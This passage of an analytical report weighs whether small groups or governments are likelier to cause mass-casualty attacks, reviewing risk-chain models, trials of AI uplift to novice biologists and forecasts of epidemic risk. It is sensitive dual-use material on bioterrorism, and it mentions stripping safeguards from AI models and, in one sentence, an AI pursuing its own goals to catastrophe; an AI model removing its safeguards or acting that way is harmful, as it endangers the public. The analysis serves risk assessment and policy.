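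In an *existential attack*, terrorists either kill people directly or provoke others into doing so. Kallenborn and Ackerman think an engineered pathogen is the only existing weapon that a small group could even plausibly make and use for a direct attack. They also discuss a hostile superintelligent AI and self-copying machines, neither of which existed when they wrote. An indirect attack would use governments' nuclear arsenals. Terrorists might deceive a country's warning systems, or stage an attack and leave false evidence that a rival country was responsible. Faked video and other AI-made disinformation could make such a deception easier, but the deception would work only if leaders reacted as the terrorists hoped, and probably only during a crisis.

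An *existential spoiler* sabotages a protective measure. If an asteroid were about to hit the Earth, a group could doom everyone by blowing up the rocket sent to deflect it. This takes little skill, but it only works if there is already a threat. Removing the safeguards from a dangerous AI system would be another example. In an interview with Stone (2023), in *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI*, Ackerman called spoilers much more plausible than direct attacks, but said terrorists could not create the original danger themselves.

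*Systemic harm* is an unintended side effect of an attack. An attack might distract governments from larger dangers, lead them to ban research the world later needs, or provoke an overreaction. For example, a government might hastily remove the safeguards from a superintelligent AI to hunt down a terrorist group.

They concluded that the likelihood of terrorists causing existential harm is "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term", but added that AI and other advances might lower the barriers considerably. Ackerman told Stone that he would not lose sleep over the danger at the moment. These assessments date from 2023, and AI models have improved greatly since. They also concern the end of civilisation, so they are much weaker evidence about the likelihood of an attack that kills a million people.

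Lowering the threshold to a million deaths changes the assessment of provoking a war more than that of any other route, because a small group has already helped provoke a war that killed more than that. In June 1914 a few young Bosnian Serbs, with weapons and help from officers in Serbian military intelligence, assassinated the heir to the Austrian throne. Governments turned the assassination into a war that killed millions. Brown University's Costs of War project estimates that violence in the wars that followed al-Qaeda's 2001 attacks has killed about 900,000 people. Neither outcome was inevitable, since Austria could have settled for less than war and the United States could have chosen not to invade Iraq.

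Governments directed much of the killing in both cases, so neither disproves the claim that a catastrophe requires a government to direct it. But the small groups also helped cause the killing, and they needed no advanced weapon. If AI made it easier to fake an attack and blame a rival, terrorists could again help provoke governments into mass killing without solving any of the problems that defeated Aum.

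## Models of which actor is the likelier cause

Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and several years to work, but it still failed at many steps. A government would probably have succeeded at most of them. But there are only about 200 governments, and far more people who might join a cult or act alone. A few researchers have built simple models to work out whether governments' greater capability matters more than the larger number of other potential actors.

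### A chain of steps

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether biohackers, disgruntled postdocs or bad governments pose the greater risk of a biological attack. Their model makes three assumptions:

- Actors differ in power, and power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.
- The chance of passing any one step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. The weakest actors nearly always fail and the strongest nearly always pass.
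- An attack succeeds only if the actor passes all of *N* independent steps.

One way to write this down, with *x* for an actor's power, is:

number of actors with power *x* ∝ *x*<sup>−α</sup>

chance of passing one step: *p*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + (*c*/*x*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

chance of passing every step: *p*(*x*)<sup>*N*</sup>

expected successes from actors with power *x* ∝ *x*<sup>−α</sup> × *p*(*x*)<sup>*N*</sup>

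Here *c* is the power that gives an actor an even chance at each step, and *k* sets how steeply the chance rises. Other S-shaped curves would give similar results.

The number of steps matters so much because a stronger actor's advantage multiplies at each step. Suppose that actors with ten times the power are ten times rarer, and that ten times the power makes a weak actor 1.8 times as likely to pass each step. Over three steps, the stronger actor is about 6 times as likely to succeed, which doesn't make up for being ten times rarer. Over six steps, it is about 34 times as likely, which more than makes up for it. More power adds little once an actor is likely to pass nearly every step, so the most likely perpetrator is powerful but not necessarily the most powerful.

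According to the abstract of *Who Should We Fear More*, the expected perpetrator of an attack would be a very powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps in an attack falls, weak actors "can quickly overtake" strong ones. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one most limits what actors can achieve.

This result is about who probably carried out an attack, given that one happened, not how likely an attack is or how many people would die. The model also ranks actors by power, not by whether they are governments. A large company or a rich cult could count as powerful, and a scientist in a state laboratory can use much of his employer's power, as Bruce Ivins did if the FBI was right that he carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks.

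### A worked example

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose there are 10 state-scale actors, each with a 90% chance of passing any step, and a million small actors, each with a 5% chance. Suppose also that all are equally willing to try and that each tries once. If an attempt takes six steps, a state-scale actor has a 53% chance of success (0.9<sup>6</sup>), and a small actor has a 1 in 64 million chance (0.05<sup>6</sup>).

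| | Expected successes by states | Expected successes by small actors | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six steps | 5.3 | 0.016 | States, about 340 to 1 |
| Four steps | 6.6 | 6.3 | Roughly even |
| Three steps | 7.3 | 125 | Small actors, about 17 to 1 |
| Six steps, with AI raising 0.05 to 0.3 | 5.3 | 729 | Small actors, about 137 to 1 |

The 729 successes are not a forecast, since nobody thinks a million people would try. Only the ratios matter here.

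With six steps, small actors become as likely a cause as states once their chance of passing each step reaches about 13%, so AI would not have to raise it to 30%. States have little room to improve. Even if AI let them pass every step with certainty, the small actors in the last row would still be the likelier cause by 73 to 1.

For small actors, making steps easier has the same effect as removing some of them. Six steps with a 0.3 chance of success each are about as hard to complete as 2.4 steps with a 0.05 chance each. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) use this part of Sandberg and Nelson's work to argue for regulating ESM3, an AI model that designs proteins. They divide an attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, a judgement they call subjective.

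How much easier AI makes each step also matters. In the six-step example, if AI raised small actors' chance of success from 0.05 to 0.3 on three steps, states would still be the more likely cause, by 1.6 to 1. If it did so on four steps, small actors would be the more likely cause, by about 4 to 1. But if it raised their chance only to 0.06 on those four steps, states would still be more likely by about 160 to 1.

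Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, did a similar calculation with real data. OpenAI had asked 100 people to write answers about five stages of a biological attack. Half could use a chatbot and the internet, and half could use only the internet. Walsh treated their accuracy scores as chances of passing each stage. The average chance of passing all five was 0.5% without the chatbot and 1.7% with it. An improvement of about 28% at each stage is enough to produce that difference.

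The calculation shows how quickly small gains compound, but it is poor evidence that chatbots triple the risk. OpenAI had found no statistically significant difference between the groups, so the gains Walsh multiplied may have been due to chance. He also accepts that planning an attack is different from carrying it out.

The last row of the table assumes that AI helps only the weak. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this, at least for cyberattacks. It models nine kinds of attack, and AI increased the total risk in seven, but neither low-level nor high-level attackers consistently benefited more. The estimates are tentative, and the researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Skilled hackers may also have more room to improve than the states in the example, which already pass each step nine times in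 ten.

### What a simple chain can hide

Walsh warns that chain models may oversimplify an attack, and that a real attack may not include every step. The number of steps also depends partly on how the modeller divides the attack. Walsh divides a biological attack into five steps, while Qureshi and colleagues use seven. With the invented chances of 0.9 and 0.05, states would be the more likely cause by 19 to 1 over five steps and by about 6,100 to 1 over seven, even if both chains described the same attack.

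Splitting one step into two should raise the probability assigned to each half, so that the chance of completing both equals the chance of completing the original step. The chance of completing the whole task is therefore what matters, and a new technology doesn't favour weak actors merely because someone can describe the task in fewer steps.

Averages can also mislead. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) explain that multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid if each probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded. But they acknowledge that their own model of cyberattacks uses the same probabilities for every type of actor and ignores correlation between the steps.

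Both omissions can change which group is the likelier cause. Suppose that 1% of the million small actors are skilled and have a 50% chance of success at each step, while the others do slightly worse than before, keeping the average chance per step at 5%. Over six steps, the 10,000 skilled actors would average about 156 successes. Small actors would then lead in expected successes by 29 to 1, instead of trailing by 340 to 1, even without help from AI. Sandberg and Nelson's continuous range of power allows for such people, but a model with only two classes of actor leaves them out. Amodei argues that ability and malice rarely occur together, which implies that very few of these 10,000 would try.

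An attacker may also have more than one way to complete a step. Anterola and colleagues account for this by multiplying the routes' chances of failure and subtracting the result from 1, so two independent routes that each have a 5% chance of success give a combined chance of 1 − 0.95<sup>2</sup>, or 9.75%. If every step in the six-step example had a second route, equally good and open to everyone, the states' lead would shrink from 340:1 to about 11:1.

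### Montague's reply

Michael Montague, in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), accepts the idea of a chain but thinks one step, finding out whether a newly designed organism would spread outside the laboratory, is "tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder" than those before it. How a disease spreads depends much more on its hosts and their behaviour than on the pathogen's genes, so nobody can work it out from the design. The developers would need to test the organism, and test it again after every change. Montague thinks that only a well-resourced organisation could do this and that intelligence agencies would have a good chance of noticing.

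He doesn't expect AI to help, because the obstacle is missing data about the outside world. He compares the problem to the equation Y = X + 7, which nobody can solve for Y without knowing X, however good they are at mathematics. This argument is good against the idea that a very intelligent system could calculate the answer, but weaker against the idea that AI could make the data cheaper to collect.

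His highest figure easily restores the states' lead in the worked example. If small actors have a one in ten million chance at one of the six steps and keep the AI-assisted 0.3 chance at each of the other five, a million of them would average about 0.00024 successes in total, and states would lead by about 22,000 to 1. The step may also be very hard for states, but they would stay ahead as long as their chance of passing it was better than about 1 in 24,000.

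Montague describes difficulty, so converting his figure into a chance of success is rough. But his argument doesn't depend on a figure that extreme. Even with AI helping at the other five steps, states would remain the likelier cause if small actors' chance of completing the hard step was below about 1 in 460.

Montague presents his paper as a challenge to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says argued that weak actors as a class "represent the bulk of the danger". But in their abstract, Sandberg and Nelson expect a powerful perpetrator, with weak actors becoming the likelier cause only as the number of steps falls. Montague may have assumed that biotechnology has already made the early steps easy enough for weak actors to overtake powerful ones. He thanks both for criticising versions of his theory, so a simple misreading seems unlikely.

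In their abstract, they also make a general version of his objection, writing that the most difficult step does most to limit actors. The disagreement is about whether biology has a step as hard as the one he describes. Nelson has since criticised the attention given to lone attackers. In an article with Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, she warned that it leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined" (quoted by almauroni in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*).

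Montague's argument covers only new organisms that could cause a global catastrophe. He thinks existing medical knowledge would limit the harm from a known disease, and he treats the escape of a natural pathogen from a laboratory as a separate problem. But if a laboratory or vaccine trial did release the 1977 influenza, a known virus killed about 700,000 people without anyone designing it. The difficulty of designing a new organism is therefore less reassuring about an event that kills a million people than about one that threatens civilisation.

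### Who would try

Montague thinks only well-resourced actors could develop such a weapon, but he worries less about states than about groups that are rich enough to do the testing, small enough to escape notice and malicious enough to want the result. He writes that states "broadly avoid biological weapons" because they have easier ways to make war. He names Aum and the followers of Rajneesh as the nearest examples of such groups, but neither fits very well. Aum probably never had a dangerous strain, and the Rajneesh group wanted to influence a local election.

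His point about states does show how much the result depends on assuming that all actors are equally willing to try. In the example with AI, small actors lead by 137 to 1, but states overtake them if each state is more than 137 times as likely to try as each small actor. If one state in a thousand would try in a given year, but only one small actor in three million, states would lead by about 22 to 1. If states would never try, small actors would lead even if very few of them were willing.

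Japan's army used biological weapons, and the Soviet Union built a huge biological weapons programme. But *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) reports no evidence that any state programme directly tried to make a weapon that could threaten humanity's existence. It also warns that deterrence could give states a reason to try, especially in an unstable world.

Torres (2016) argues in *Who would destroy the world?* that most states and most terrorists would not want to destroy humanity, because their goals require people to survive. The Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by wiping everyone out, and North Korea's leaders could lose control of their territory in the famine that might follow a full nuclear war. But several governments have killed a million people and continued to rule.

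AI could also change how many people attempt attacks. Kempkey and colleagues consider whether help with planning would mainly increase the number of attempts or the chance that each one succeeds. It could do both, because people who expect to fail may never attempt an attack.

These guesses about ability and intent lead to different policies. An Effective Altruism Forum post called *how i think about catastrophic biological risk part ii* attributes most of the risk to poorly resourced actors, because it assumes many people would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. It therefore favours screening DNA orders and improving safeguards on AI models. Montague thinks such restrictions achieve little, because any organisation able to pass the hard step could get around them, and he would spend more on intelligence gathering. The choice between these policies depends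 largely on whether Montague is right about the hard step.

### Torres's doomsday buttons

Torres's calculation about accidental disaster gives 500 people a "doomsday button" and each of them a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup> ≈ 99.3%

This assumes that the accidents are independent, which Torres doesn't say. Suppose all the buttons have the same safety catch, which has a 50% chance of working. If it works, it prevents every accident, and if it doesn't, each person has a 2% chance of pressing the button. Each person's overall risk is still 1%, but the chance of collapse drops to about 50%. If the only risk were a shared fault that set off every button at once, the chance of collapse would be just 1%.

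Dependence can increase the risk over a longer period, though. If a safeguard prevents catastrophe for a decade, people may stop looking for faults in it, and one change in its design could then expose everyone.

The button is a bigger assumption than independence because it reduces the risk chain to a single step, with the difficult work already done. If each of Torres's 500 people instead had to pass six steps, with a 5% chance at each, the chance of even one success would be about 1 in 130,000. His calculation therefore illustrates what could happen once dangerous tools become widely available, but it doesn't show that AI will make them widely available.

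Even someone who already handles dangerous pathogens has less than a 1% chance per decade of ending civilisation. Most laboratory accidents infect nobody outside the laboratory, and a pathogen that does escape must spread widely before it can kill a million people.

### Bostrom's kinds of vulnerability

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts these dangers into types instead of estimating which actor is the likelier cause. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn useful inventions and some with mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that invents it. He defines devastation as killing at least 15% of the world's population or more than halving economic output for over a decade.

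He describes four types:

- **Type 1:** mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can bring it about. His example is an imagined history in which individuals could make nuclear weapons from ordinary materials.
- **Type 2a:** powerful actors can cause devastation and have an incentive to do it, for example if a country could destroy its rivals by striking first and expect to survive.
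- **Type 2b:** a great many actors each gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the total is devastating. A much worse form of global warming would fit.
- **Type 0:** a technology has a hidden danger, and its inventors cause the devastation by accident. Before the first nuclear test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

Small groups and individuals are the main danger in type 1 worlds, while type 2a applies to governments more than to anyone else. In terms of Sandberg and Nelson's model, a type 1 technology leaves so few hard steps that almost anyone can complete them. A type 2a technology can be dangerous even if every step stays hard, because powerful actors can complete the steps and the technology gives them a reason to try.

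Type 2b is diffuse harm, which a risk chain doesn't describe well because no single actor is trying to complete it. The model also has no obvious place for an AI system that causes a catastrophe while pursuing its own goals, unless we count the system as an actor. A ranking of attackers therefore leaves out some ways AI could kill a million people without a government's order.

Bostrom doesn't rank the types by likelihood, and he presents the hypothesis as possible but unproven. But he shows that the two types need different remedies. Type 1 calls for policing that can stop almost every dangerous individual, while type 2 calls for governments, companies and everyone else to coordinate much better than they do now. A government able to watch everyone closely enough to prevent a type 1 disaster would also have extraordinary power over its own people, which Bostrom recognises as a danger.

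### Which numbers come from measurement

Most of the numbers that determine whether states or small actors lead are guesses.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Number of states | A count, though deciding which ones have the means requires judgement |
| Number of small actors | Partly counts of people with relevant training, and partly guesses about who has access to AI and equipment |
| Distribution of power | Assumption; no agreed scale measures an actor's power |
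| Number of steps | The modeller's choice |
| Small actors' chance at each step | Trials for some steps, and judgement for the rest |
| States' chance at each step | A few past programmes, many of them secret |
| Difficulty of Montague's hard step | An argument from biology, without a direct measurement |
| Willingness to try | Guesses based on a few cases |
| Independence between actors and between steps | Assumption |

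In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) starts from rough numbers of people with relevant education. But he has to judge how many of them would attempt an attack, and he puts this at less than one in a million a year.

Anterola and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried to set common thresholds for dangerous AI models. For cyberattacks, they used an outside estimate of global damage of about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. But they chose the success rates and numbers of attacks themselves, for illustration. For biological attacks, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical threshold.

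Anterola and colleagues' model also multiplies the harm by a factor that depends on how a company releases its AI. Openly published models can get a higher factor than models offered through a company's service, because users can copy them and remove their safeguards. Sandberg and Nelson's chain lacks this sensible adjustment, but Anterola and colleagues say the evidence for the size of the factor is the weakest in their cyber model.

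Small actors' chance of passing a step is the easiest of the uncertain inputs to test. A trial with a few dozen volunteers in each group could usually distinguish a 5% success rate from a 30% one, a difference large enough to change which actor is the likelier cause in the six-step example. But the volunteers would be asked to try, so the trial couldn't measure how many people would try on their own.

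## Trials and forecasts of what AI adds to small actors

Researchers can partly test whether AI would turn a novice into a capable attacker by giving some volunteers an AI model and others only the internet, then comparing how they do. Most of these trials have asked people to write plans or answer questions. One large trial put them in a laboratory, and it is the best evidence so far on whether AI can teach the hands-on skills that Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

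### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers worked alone on five tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

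Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five people without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be luck.

The AI group did better on some parts of the work. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might lower the chance of success by about a quarter or multiply it by more than two and a half. They hadn't planned this analysis before the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison.

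The same analysis puts the gain for completing the core sequence at about 1.3 times, with an interval that also includes no gain. Multiplying the 1.4-fold gain across three tasks, as Walsh did across the steps of an attack with OpenAI's scores, would give a nearly threefold gain. Gains don't have to multiply if the people who succeed at one task are mostly the people who would succeed at the others.

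The trial was too small to reliably detect a modest benefit. The researchers planned it assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. So few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

The trial's findings suggest some reasons why AI didn't help more. The models often suggested the wrong materials for assembling DNA, and a novice may not know enough to recognise a bad answer. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, people who had AI came to think it was less useful, while people who didn't have it became surer that it would have helped.

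This fits the sceptics' view that written advice is a poor substitute for practice, but the results for growing cells are harder for them to explain. The researchers expected novices to find this hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of those without AI taught themselves.

The trial was easier than an attacker's task in some ways, because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, some tasks were simpler than the real ones, and the volunteers didn't have to combine the tasks or hide what they were doing. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, and could learn to use AI better than the volunteers did after four hours of training. The 6.6% is therefore a poor guide to how many novices could make a dangerous virus at home.

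### Plans and computer tests

In the best-known early trial, published in 2024, RAND asked small teams to plan a biological attack. Judges rated the plans of teams with AI about as workable as those of teams with only the internet. RAND used models from the summer of 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger planning study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. The paper's co-authors include Gary Ackerman, who wrote about existential terrorism with Kallenborn. Volunteers with little relevant training planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties, and experts scored the plans without knowing which had AI help. The experts sometimes rated the AI-assisted instructions as highly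 as a specialist's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a meaningful improvement only for radiological attacks. Those attacks scatter radioactive material and are very unlikely to kill even thousands of people.

AI made far more difference in a study of biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The AI models often did better on their own than the novices did with them, so the novices weren't using the models as well as they could have.

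There is less evidence on the models of 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which people had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Some used Beam, which was then unreleased, and others used Kimi K3, which was already available. This comparison can show what Beam would add to the existing danger, but not how much AI helps compared with the internet alone. The company says the result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. It has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. Until results from such trials are available, the best laboratory evidence comes from models that are more than a year old.

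### Why Anthropic's figure is higher

Hong and colleagues' estimate is lower than the doubling or tripling that Amodei reported from Anthropic's mid-2025 measurements. Their interval for a typical task includes a doubling but not a tripling.

The volunteers in the laboratory could use Claude Opus 4 with its biological filters off. These measurements had led Anthropic to make it the first model released with its stricter biological safeguards. Older models or stricter safeguards therefore can't explain the difference.

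A more likely explanation is that Anthropic was measuring something else. Amodei doesn't describe the measurements in his essay, but in May 2025 Anthropic published a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Gupta and colleagues, in a comparison of published studies, list the improvement as 2.53 times with Opus 4 and 1.70 times with the smaller Sonnet 4. If Amodei had this trial in mind, "likelihood of success" overstated the result, because a plan can score well and still lack one vital step, and its writer may not be able to carry it out.

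Experts also ask better questions than novices. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test the biosecurity organisation SecureBio designed to measure hands-on knowledge. But experts wrote the questions, and a novice whose experiment has failed may not know what to describe or which answer to trust. Transformer also reports that in tests by Google and Anthropic, models generally helped experts work faster but confused novices.

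If that pattern holds, AI may help a disgruntled virologist more than it helps the disturbed loner Amodei worries about. Such virologists are far rarer than such loners, but each starts with a much better chance of success.

### Turning a trial result into a yearly risk

A trial can show that AI helps more people make a virus, but the risk also depends on how many of them would want to use it. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the laboratory trial, built a model that combines both factors. It covers only "lone wolves", which he defines as one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people, a hundredth of this report's threshold for a catastrophe.

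His model is a risk chain with six parameters, which he multiplies together:

deaths per year = *A* × *L* × *O* × *R* × *E* × *D*

- *A* is the number of people with enough money to try.
- *L* is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory.
- *O* is the share of those who would also get past practical obstacles, such as setting up the laboratory and avoiding the police.
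- *R* is the share who would try in a given year.
- *E* is the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic.
- *D* is the number of deaths if it does.

He estimates the first four separately for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else. These are his best guesses without further help from AI:

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
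|---|---|---|---|
| *A*: people with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| *L*: could make a known virus | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| *O*: would get past practical obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| *R*: would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Attacks per year (*A* × *L* × *O* × *R*) | 0.0060 | 0.0020 | 0.0007 |

(Righetti's summary table labels *O* as the share who would be caught or stopped, but he uses it as the share who would succeed.)

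For the biology PhDs, the calculation is 150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 × 0.0000003, or about 0.0060 attacks a year. The three groups together give about 0.0087, which is one attack every 115 years. Righetti puts *E* at 20%, so the chance of an epidemic is about 0.17% a year.

He reports 0.15%. The figures differ because he took the median of 100,000 simulations that drew each input from a range, rather than multiplying his best guesses. The ranges are lopsided, and the median of a sum of lopsided quantities generally differs from the sum of their medians. His tables are also inconsistent about *O*, which is 26% for the two less expert groups elsewhere in the report. That value would lower the hand calculation to 0.16%.

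The gap is wider for deaths. Multiplying 0.17% by his 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives about 4,300 deaths a year, but he reports 2,000. The 2.5 million is roughly the average of a range from 100,000 to 10 million, and a few very large epidemics raise that average. They affect a median much less.

This makes "expected deaths" a misleading name for the 2,000. An expected value is a mean, which we need in order to compare a small chance of a huge disaster with an ordinary cause of death. If his simulated results roughly follow a lognormal curve, as products of uncertain numbers often do, the mean would be about four times the median.

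### Where the guesses come from

Some of the inputs have decent evidence, such as government counts of degrees and historians' estimates of the death tolls of natural epidemics. For others, Righetti relied on comparisons. To estimate how many people would get past practical obstacles, he considered the share of individuals seeking biological weapons who obtained one (about 21%), the share of elaborate heists that succeeded (18 of 23), and the share of plots against US presidents since the Second World War that at least injured the target (two of 32). He adjusted his figures upward because someone able to make a virus is probably also better than most people at avoiding mistakes.

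Righetti has the least evidence for his estimate of how many people would be willing to try. A colleague who searched records of past plots found about two science graduates in roughly 30 years who might have sought an epidemic weapon if they could have made one. Righetti's rate of 0.03 per million a year implies about 18 attempts among graduates in that time. He chose a higher rate than the records suggest partly because attempts to kill US presidents are more common, and partly because the police may not publicise plots that fail. Those are reasonable grounds for a higher rate, but they don't establish whether it should be three or thirty times what the records suggest.

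Righetti estimates from earlier plots and forecasters' judgements that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort required doubles. Of those who work at it for a month, about 16% would still be working after six months and 8% after a year. In the forecasts he uses, most of the graduates who succeed have worked for at least a year, so AI would have to speed up the learning a great deal to help the much larger number who would otherwise give up.

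The laboratory trial ended after eight weeks, so it can't show whether AI makes much difference to the few people who persist longer than that. It may also overstate how many people would keep going, because Hong and colleagues paid the volunteers by the hour, and 84% of them attended nearly every session.

### What AI help changes

Righetti's main scenario assumes that AI models pass two tests. In the first, a three-month trial, AI must raise the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus by ten percentage points. In the second, it must help graduates write attack plans that expert judges consider satisfactory.

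He then raises *L* from 1% to 11% for graduates, from 20% to 40% for biology PhDs, and from 0.1% to 1% for everyone else. He also doubles the share of non-PhDs who would try, since people are more likely to try if they expect to succeed. He leaves *O* unchanged, assuming that AI's help with practical obstacles would be offset by the lower average ability of the extra people able to make a virus.

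The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and median deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The hand calculation using the best guesses from the summary table gives about 1.4%.

In the hand calculation, AI also changes who the likely attacker is. Without AI, biology PhDs account for about 70% of the risk, even though science graduates outnumber them by more than 100 to 1. With AI help, science graduates account for 63% and PhDs for 18%. Sandberg and Nelson described this shift from strong to weak actors, but here all the actors are outside governments.

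Nearly half of the increase comes from assuming that AI makes people more willing to try, which none of the trials tested. If AI only improved people's skills, the hand calculation would give about 0.8% instead of 1.4%.

The models of mid-2025 don't seem to have met Righetti's laboratory test. In the trial, the AI group's completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the internet group's, with a 95% interval from roughly 10 points lower to 7 points higher, so a ten-point gain looks unlikely. The comparison is inexact because the trial was shorter than Righetti's test and used separate, simplified tasks. But it suggests that his higher figure described a possible future rather than the models in use when he wrote the report. Whether the models of late 2026 would pass is unknown.

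Righetti also considers AI that could identify viruses more likely to cause a severe epidemic. The yearly chance then rises only a little further, to 1.3%, but median deaths rise to 52,000 because the epidemics are worse. Montague would probably reject this scenario, since he doesn't expect AI to help predict how a new organism would spread.

### What the forecasters thought

Righetti paid six subject experts and five *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, to review the model and give their own estimates. The experts included Ackerman and Kathleen Vogel, whose research on tacit knowledge supports the sceptics. The figures below are medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

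| | Yearly chance of an epidemic now | With AI help | Deaths per year now | With AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |
| The six experts | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

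The medians agree more closely than the individual estimates do. For some inputs, one reviewer's whole range lay above another's. The reviewers had also read a draft containing Righetti's estimates before giving theirs, which probably drew their answers toward his. He acknowledges this risk and points to a larger survey whose participants hadn't seen his numbers.

The Forecasting Research Institute published that survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters in 2025. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI model could match a team of leading virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but later testing indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by the spring of 2025.

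A separate group of experts and superforecasters overestimated how well volunteers would do in the laboratory trial. They predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. Together with the earlier error, this suggests that forecasters underestimated how quickly models would learn virology and overestimated what novices would do with the help. The errors also give reason to doubt the 1.5% estimate, because the volunteers gained little even though the models they used included those that met the estimate's condition.

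The survey's estimates of willingness to attack varied too widely to be much use. For science graduates, they ranged from 0.01 to 100 attempts per million people a year. The highest estimate would mean about 2,000 graduates attempting an attack every year, which is not credible. Righetti suspected that some respondents had misread the question, and relied more on his comparisons with other kinds of violence.

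The survey's overall figure isn't comparable with Righetti's, because it covers any human-caused epidemic, including one caused by a government or a careless laboratory. He uses more detailed answers, which distinguish individuals by training (for example, biology PhDs from science graduates) but include no matching estimate for a state.

### Why these figures cannot rank small groups against governments

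Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI has the most room to help them. That is a good reason to study them, but it doesn't show whether they are the largest danger. He says misuse by states needs separate analysis, and his estimate is better seen as a lower bound on total biological risk. The estimate also leaves out terrorist groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, which had too many people working on its weapons to count as a lone attacker.

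Whether governments or lone attackers appear more dangerous depends on where in Righetti's interval the true rate lies. If half of the epidemics in Righetti's AI scenario killed at least a million people, which is probably generous, lone attackers would cause a catastrophe about once in 190 years. Clauset's data suggest that a war between states kills a million people in battle roughly once in 50 years, so governments would appear nearly four times as dangerous. But at the top of Righetti's interval, lone attackers would cause a catastrophe about once in 16 years and would appear more dangerous than governments.

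Neither ranking means much, because Righetti's figure includes help from AI and the figure for wars doesn't. The record of wars also leaves out civilians whom governments kill outside battle, and any future use of biological weapons by a state.

Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. This doesn't necessarily support the view that governments are the main danger, because the article's example of a sophisticated actor is a disgruntled virology postdoc, who has years of training but isn't acting on a government's orders.

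A fair comparison would need the same estimates for states: how many could make such a weapon, how often their leaders would want to use it, and how much AI would change either. Trials could measure part of this by giving AI to experienced teams instead of novices, but they couldn't measure a government's intentions. For a state that already has the laboratories and staff, those intentions may matter more than any knowledge AI could add.

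## How governments use AI in war, repression and the seizure of power

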